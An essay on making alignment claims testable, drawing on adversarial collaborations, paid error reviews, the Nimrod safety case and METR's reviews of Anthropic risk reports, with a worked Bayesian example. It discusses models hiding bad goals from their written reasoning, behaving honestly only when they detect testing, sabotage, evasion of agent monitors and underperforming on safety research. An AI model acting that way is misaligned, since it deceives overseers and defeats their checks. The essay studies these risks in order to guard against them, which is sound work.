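In most public exchanges about AI risk, the people defending a view also judged whether they had defended it well, and hardly any said beforehand what would count as failure. Researchers in other fields have tried several fixes for these problems, and AI companies have begun to let outsiders review their safety reports. Their experience suggests some practices for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

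### Adversarial collaboration

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman offered adversarial collaboration as a substitute for the usual cycle of critique, reply and rejoinder. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists its steps: opponents work out exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, then jointly gather and publish that evidence, whichever side it favours.

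Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020) concluded in *How Do Scientific Views Change?* that senior researchers will not usually give up a favoured theory, but that their theories grow more alike because all of them must explain the same results. They drew this conclusion from several years of joint work by three laboratories with different theories of working memory, the small amount of information people can hold in mind while doing something else. The laboratories tested how well people of different ages remembered letters while doing arithmetic. They registered their predictions in advance and ran each study in two laboratories.

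Revising a theory after each result is progress if each revised theory makes a new prediction that could fail. A researcher who only adjusts her theory to fit each result is doing what the defenders of vitamin E did when they explained away the trials.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and heard from 29. About a third said their beliefs had changed, about a quarter said they had not, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, though serious conflicts were rare. All the respondents' projects were finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably overstates the format's success.

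The best-known recent example is a study of consciousness that *Nature* published in April 2025, in which the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories on 256 people. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished. Both sides agreed to these predictions in advance, and researchers with no stake in either theory collected the data. They did not find the lasting synchronisation and mostly did not find the second burst.

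Each theory had failed an important prediction, but its supporters kept it. After the team announced its first results in 2023, a group of 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their objections was that the experiments had tested predictions with little connection to the theory's central ideas. If so, even a complete success would have supported the theory only slightly. Lucia Melloni, who helped lead the project, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the two sides are supposed to accept the methods beforehand and be willing to change their minds, but that whether people can do so is an open question. The two sides had agreed on what each theory predicted, but a failed prediction is unlikely to resolve much unless they also agree on how much it should count against the theory.

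A study of political rigidity had a similar gap. Some psychologists think conservatives are more rigid than liberals, others that the two are equally rigid, and others that extremists on both sides are the most rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought the three groups together. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and kept the only one that everyone accepted, which was how far people move their beliefs towards new evidence. The colleague who analysed the data had not helped design the study or taken a side in work where she was lead author.

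Among 6,181 Americans, a one-standard-deviation increase in self-described conservatism went with about one point less movement on a scale from −100 to 100, and a similar increase in extremism went with 1 to 1.5 points less. Everyone accepted these figures, but the team had deliberately not agreed how large an effect would have to be to matter, because it considered any cut-off arbitrary. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that people who think conservatives are more rigid and people who think the two sides are equally rigid can both claim reasonably strong support from the results.

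Any cut-off would have been arbitrary, but each group could have written down its own before seeing the data, which would have stopped it from choosing one that suited the results. The project did narrow the dispute, since nobody on the team can now claim that conservatism strongly predicts this kind of rigidity.

AI may make such projects easier to run. In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported on one in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models extracted each camp's claims, organised the disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. Two preregistered experiments found the extra overestimation, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses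 converged. Mellers and colleagues did not compare the project with one that used no AI, so the convergence may be due more to the clear result or the format than to the models.

### Paying people to find errors

Paying someone to check existing work is cheaper than an adversarial collaboration, which requires new research. The ERROR programme, which Malte Elson and colleagues started at the University of Bern in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine an influential paper, and up to 2,500 more depending on the severity of the errors they find. Authors receive 250 francs for taking part and another 250 if the reviewer finds at most minor errors.

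This changes the incentives for both reviewers and authors. An ordinary reviewer gains nothing by spending a week rerunning someone's code, and an author has little reason to hand over the files. But the programme needs the authors' consent, and authors who doubt their own results may refuse. A low error rate among volunteered papers would therefore be weak evidence about other papers. The programme is also too new for anyone to know whether its reports change what scientists believe.

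Paying critics works better for calculations than for forecasts. A reviewer can show that a formula is wrong, as titotal did with the AI 2027 timelines model, whose authors paid $500 for the criticism. Showing that a 40% estimate should have been 20% is much harder, so someone has to decide which complaints deserve payment. In a 2020 trial by the psychologist Nicholas Coles and colleagues, reviewers earned money for each critical error they found in a draft study, and a neutral arbiter decided which errors were critical.

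### The Nimrod safety case

Engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. AI companies have begun to write similar documents, so the ways a safety case can fail are relevant to AI too.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, wrote in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe and caused the fire. The aircraft's recent safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books. The review concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

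Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's explanation that the people involved in the safety case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that their task was to collect documents showing that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps. Such an exercise would probably have concluded that the aircraft was safe whether or not it was.

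Thirty years of safe flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If a hidden fault gave the fleet a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year, the fleet would still have a 55% chance of flying for 30 years without one. Someone who began by thinking the fault was as likely to be present as absent should, after those 30 years, still put the chance that it is present at 35%. Engineers had also modified the aircraft during that time, so the early record covered a somewhat different machine.

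In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the military system's failings, including prior assumptions of safety, excessive length, outsourcing and audits that checked only whether people had followed the process. His review had proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name might remind authors to look for danger, but they could still fill in the document mechanically.

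This is a single disaster, so it does not show how often safety cases fail, and hindsight bias may have affected the review's findings. But it does show that people can produce an expensive document, with outside contractors and an independent adviser, without testing its main assumption.

### Outside review of AI companies' safety reports

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other had released, and in August both published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in many tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, apparently because they were unsure of the answers.

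A test run by a rival is better than one a company designs for itself, because the rival has the expertise and the motive to find faults. But each company tested the other's models, not the other's argument that those models were safe, and neither appears to have withdrawn a safety claim as a result.

METR has reviewed the arguments themselves. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was very little risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the report. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic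 had revised the report in response.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether a model could pursue bad goals without revealing them in its written reasoning. Anthropic thought its Opus 4 model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple reasoning about bad goals might never appear in writing, and this possibility made it slightly less confident in the report's conclusion. METR also asked Anthropic to identify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out differently.

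In a later review, METR accepted a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its Opus 4.6 model automating research. Most of its capability tests had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the survey:

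- On the most important question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- The introduction told staff that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The table containing the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
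- Five people at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same for the people who had given reassuring answers.
- Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

Staff may have misunderstood the question, as Anthropic said, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them. But checking only the worrying answers corrects mistakes in one direction. If three people had mistakenly overstated the model's ability and three had mistakenly understated it, Anthropic would have found only the overstatements.

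METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This was reasonable, but someone who heard only that an independent reviewer agreed with Anthropic would not know that the reviewer found the report's evidence inadequate. METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey, while the conclusion stayed the same.

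Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic made that change before METR's staff reviewed the section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions while the company was checking the text.

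The review that changed the most minds was probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure described as plausible. After almost three months of access to internal data and staff, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

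Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that many readers also changed their estimates. The result did not surprise him, but other people's surprise did. When a result surprises the reviewers, that suggests they did not decide it in advance.

Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. It is unclear whether METR's work influenced Anthropic's statement.

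Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason to withhold it if faster progress is dangerous, but the redactions mean that outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning and have to rely on its judgement.

### A procedure in six steps

These cases suggest a procedure that a research team could follow for an important claim about alignment, whether the claim is that a method is safe or dangerous.

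1. The team writes down the claim, the conditions under which it should hold, and its credence. The evidence for this step is indirect. Carlsmith's move from 5% to over 10% is easy to follow because he had published the first figure, whereas nobody outside Open Philanthropy can tell how far its contest judges moved.

2. The team lists the possible results of a test, including some that would lower its credence, and says how far each would move it. The disputes over consciousness and political rigidity show what can happen when researchers skip part of this step. The figures themselves rest on judgement, and people's first answers can be poor, as the 2023 study of AI cruxes found.

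3. People who doubt the claim choose the critic and approve the team's summary of their case. Experiments in which sincere dissenters provoked more balanced thinking than devil's advocates support using a real opponent. No experiment appears to have tested whether opponents should choose the critic, so that part rests on judgement alone.

4. Someone outside the team judges its reply. There is good evidence for taking this decision away from the authors, because people often accept arguments of their own that they would reject from someone else. Whether one neutral judge works better than a panel with members from both sides is a matter of judgement.

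5. The team publishes its new credence and the points it could not answer. Authors' own admissions seem to influence readers more than other people's rebuttals do, judging by the experiments on invalidated findings and the fisheries citations.

6. The team and the critic return to the claim on a date they set at the start. This step rests on judgement alone. The reason for it is that AI companies replace their models within months, so a conclusion can become outdated before anyone notices.

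Nobody appears to have tested all six steps together. The first teams to try them could randomly assign some claims to ordinary review and compare how many errors each method finds.

### An invented claim about honesty

Suppose a team at an AI company says it has developed a training method that keeps models honest as they grow more capable. That claim is too vague to test, so the team makes a narrower one about one kind of honesty. It predicts that the company's next two generations of models, if trained with the method, will admit at least 98% of their task failures, even when nobody seems to be checking. The team's credence in this prediction is 80%. That figure already reflects its successful tests on current models, so the team cannot count those tests again later.

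Researchers who doubt the claim choose a critic, who gives it a 30% chance of being true. She approves a one-page summary of the case against it, which is that the method may teach models to admit only the failures people are likely to discover. She then writes tasks the team has not seen, some of them impossible to complete. Before she gives them to the first of the new models, both sides agree on how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

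| Share of failures the model admits | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Team's credence afterwards (from 80%) | Critic's credence afterwards (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 98% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 94% | 63% |
| 90% to 98% | 0.17 | 0.35 | 66% | 17% |
| Below 90% | 0.03 | 0.45 | 21% | 3% |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. For the top row, the team's credence is (0.80 × 0.80) ÷ (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20), or 94%. Weighted by how likely the team thinks each result is, its three possible credences average 80%, the same as its credence before the test, so it cannot expect the test to raise its credence. Staff currently check a sample of the model's reports by hand, and the team says it will recommend ending those checks only if its credence reaches 90%.

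Before the test, the critic points out that a model might admit its failures only when it recognises that it is being tested. If both sides think this is likely, they should raise the probability of getting the top result if the claim is false, perhaps from 0.20 to 0.60. The team's credence after that result would then be only 84%. Settling this beforehand stops the critic from later dismissing a success as a trick, and stops the team from treating it as stronger evidence than it is.

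The two sides agree that the critic has disguised her tasks well enough to keep the original figures. The model fails 1,000 tasks and reports 940 of those failures. The team replies that in many of the other 60 cases the model had no way to detect its failure, so its silence was not dishonest. This objection is reasonable and can be checked. An outside judge reads all 60 cases without knowing which ones the team disputes, and accepts the explanation for 25.

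Without those 25, the model admitted 940 of 975 failures, or 96.4%. The reply was partly right, but the result stays in the same row because the judge would have had to accept at least 41 such cases to bring the figure up to 98%. The team's credence is therefore 66%, and the hand checks continue. If the team wants to call the tasks unrealistic, it can consider the opposite by asking whether it would have said so if the model had admitted 99%.

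The critic's credence has fallen from 30% to 17%, so the two sides are almost as far apart as before. Both responded correctly to the same result, and the test still affected a decision. The team publishes the new figure along with two points it could not answer: why the model concealed the remaining 35 failures, and whether the second new generation will behave differently. Both sides agree to return to the claim when that model is ready or in six months, whichever comes first.

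A researcher who worries that a training method will make models deceptive could use the same steps to test that claim. Optimists would choose the critic, and the researcher would have to say in advance how much less confident she would be in the claim if a model trained this way turned out to be honest.

### Time and money

A careful review takes weeks or months. METR began its review of the survey on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. If companies had to wait for a full review of every claim, they would probably review fewer claims or make vaguer ones.

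The full procedure is therefore worth using only when a result could change an important decision, such as whether to release a model or remove a safeguard. A shorter exercise can also be useful. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. For less important claims, a team could publish how confident it is and what result would lower that confidence, which might take an afternoon.

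### Ways to game the procedure

The team in the example could protect itself by exaggerating how often a good method fails the test. Suppose it gave the worst result a probability of 0.30 if the claim were true, instead of 0.03, and lowered the probability of the best result to match. Its credence in the claim would then fall only to 73% after the worst result, but would still rise to 91% after the best. The critic should therefore have to accept the team's figures, or both sides should publish their own.

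A team could also choose a claim so narrow that it is almost certainly true, and let readers assume that the review covered something broader. The critic can object to this when she is asked to approve the summary. A critic who is paid for each flaw she finds may report many trivial ones, and one who has built a career on doubting the method may write tasks that no honest model could pass. Running the tasks on a model that both sides already consider honest would show whether an honest model can pass them.

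A company that can veto the publication of reviews can block the unfavourable ones, so that the public sees only favourable reviews, even if every published review is accurate. A company should therefore announce each review when it begins. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the 2026 review of the survey was under way, which would have made a veto noticeable.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further, because participating companies had no right to approve its industry-wide findings. But METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

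### Too few critics and shared funders

The people who understand AI training best mostly work for AI companies, and many sceptics of AI risk have little interest in a long debate about it. One commenter on *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* predicted that the main difficulty would be finding a competent sceptic who cared enough to take part. Another noted that many teams had dropped out of an earlier adversarial collaboration contest. Paying critics for their time would help, as would asking for a few weeks of work on a specific claim instead of months on the whole dispute.

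Companies also tend to choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A request from the trust would take the choice of reviewer away from the people who wrote the report, though it would not let opponents choose.

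A reviewer that the company doesn't pay may still have connections to it. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, then co-led by Holden Karnofsky, recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR. Karnofsky later helped write Anthropic's pilot report. This does not show that METR's reviews are biased. METR has since raised commitments of about $71 million, and it has published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid.

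A shared outlook can also cause errors in either direction. Reviewers who worry about AI may too readily believe that it is accelerating research, while reviewers who know and like a company's staff may too readily trust the staff's account of a survey. If two reviewers would make the same mistake, their agreement is little better evidence than one reviewer's opinion. A second reviewer with a different funder and view of AI risk would add more, especially if both wrote down their conclusions before comparing them.

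### AI reviewers

AI could ease the shortage of critics, since a model can read every line of a long report and check its calculations within minutes. The study by Mellers and colleagues used AI for fairly safe tasks, because both camps could correct its summaries and researchers refined the experiments it drafted. Asking AI to judge whether a safety claim is sound would be riskier, because a mistake might go unnoticed.

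A model might also perform worse on safety research than on other tasks without disclosing this. If it searches poorly for errors and reports none, its report is very weak evidence that a claim is sound.

A team can measure this by counting how many planted errors the AI finds in several documents. The critic should plant the errors, since the team might choose ones it knows the model can find. The team should describe some of the documents as safety research and others as ordinary research, and check whether the AI finds fewer errors in the first group. The AI should preferably come from a different company than the one whose claim is under review, and a person should still check the points on which the decision depends.
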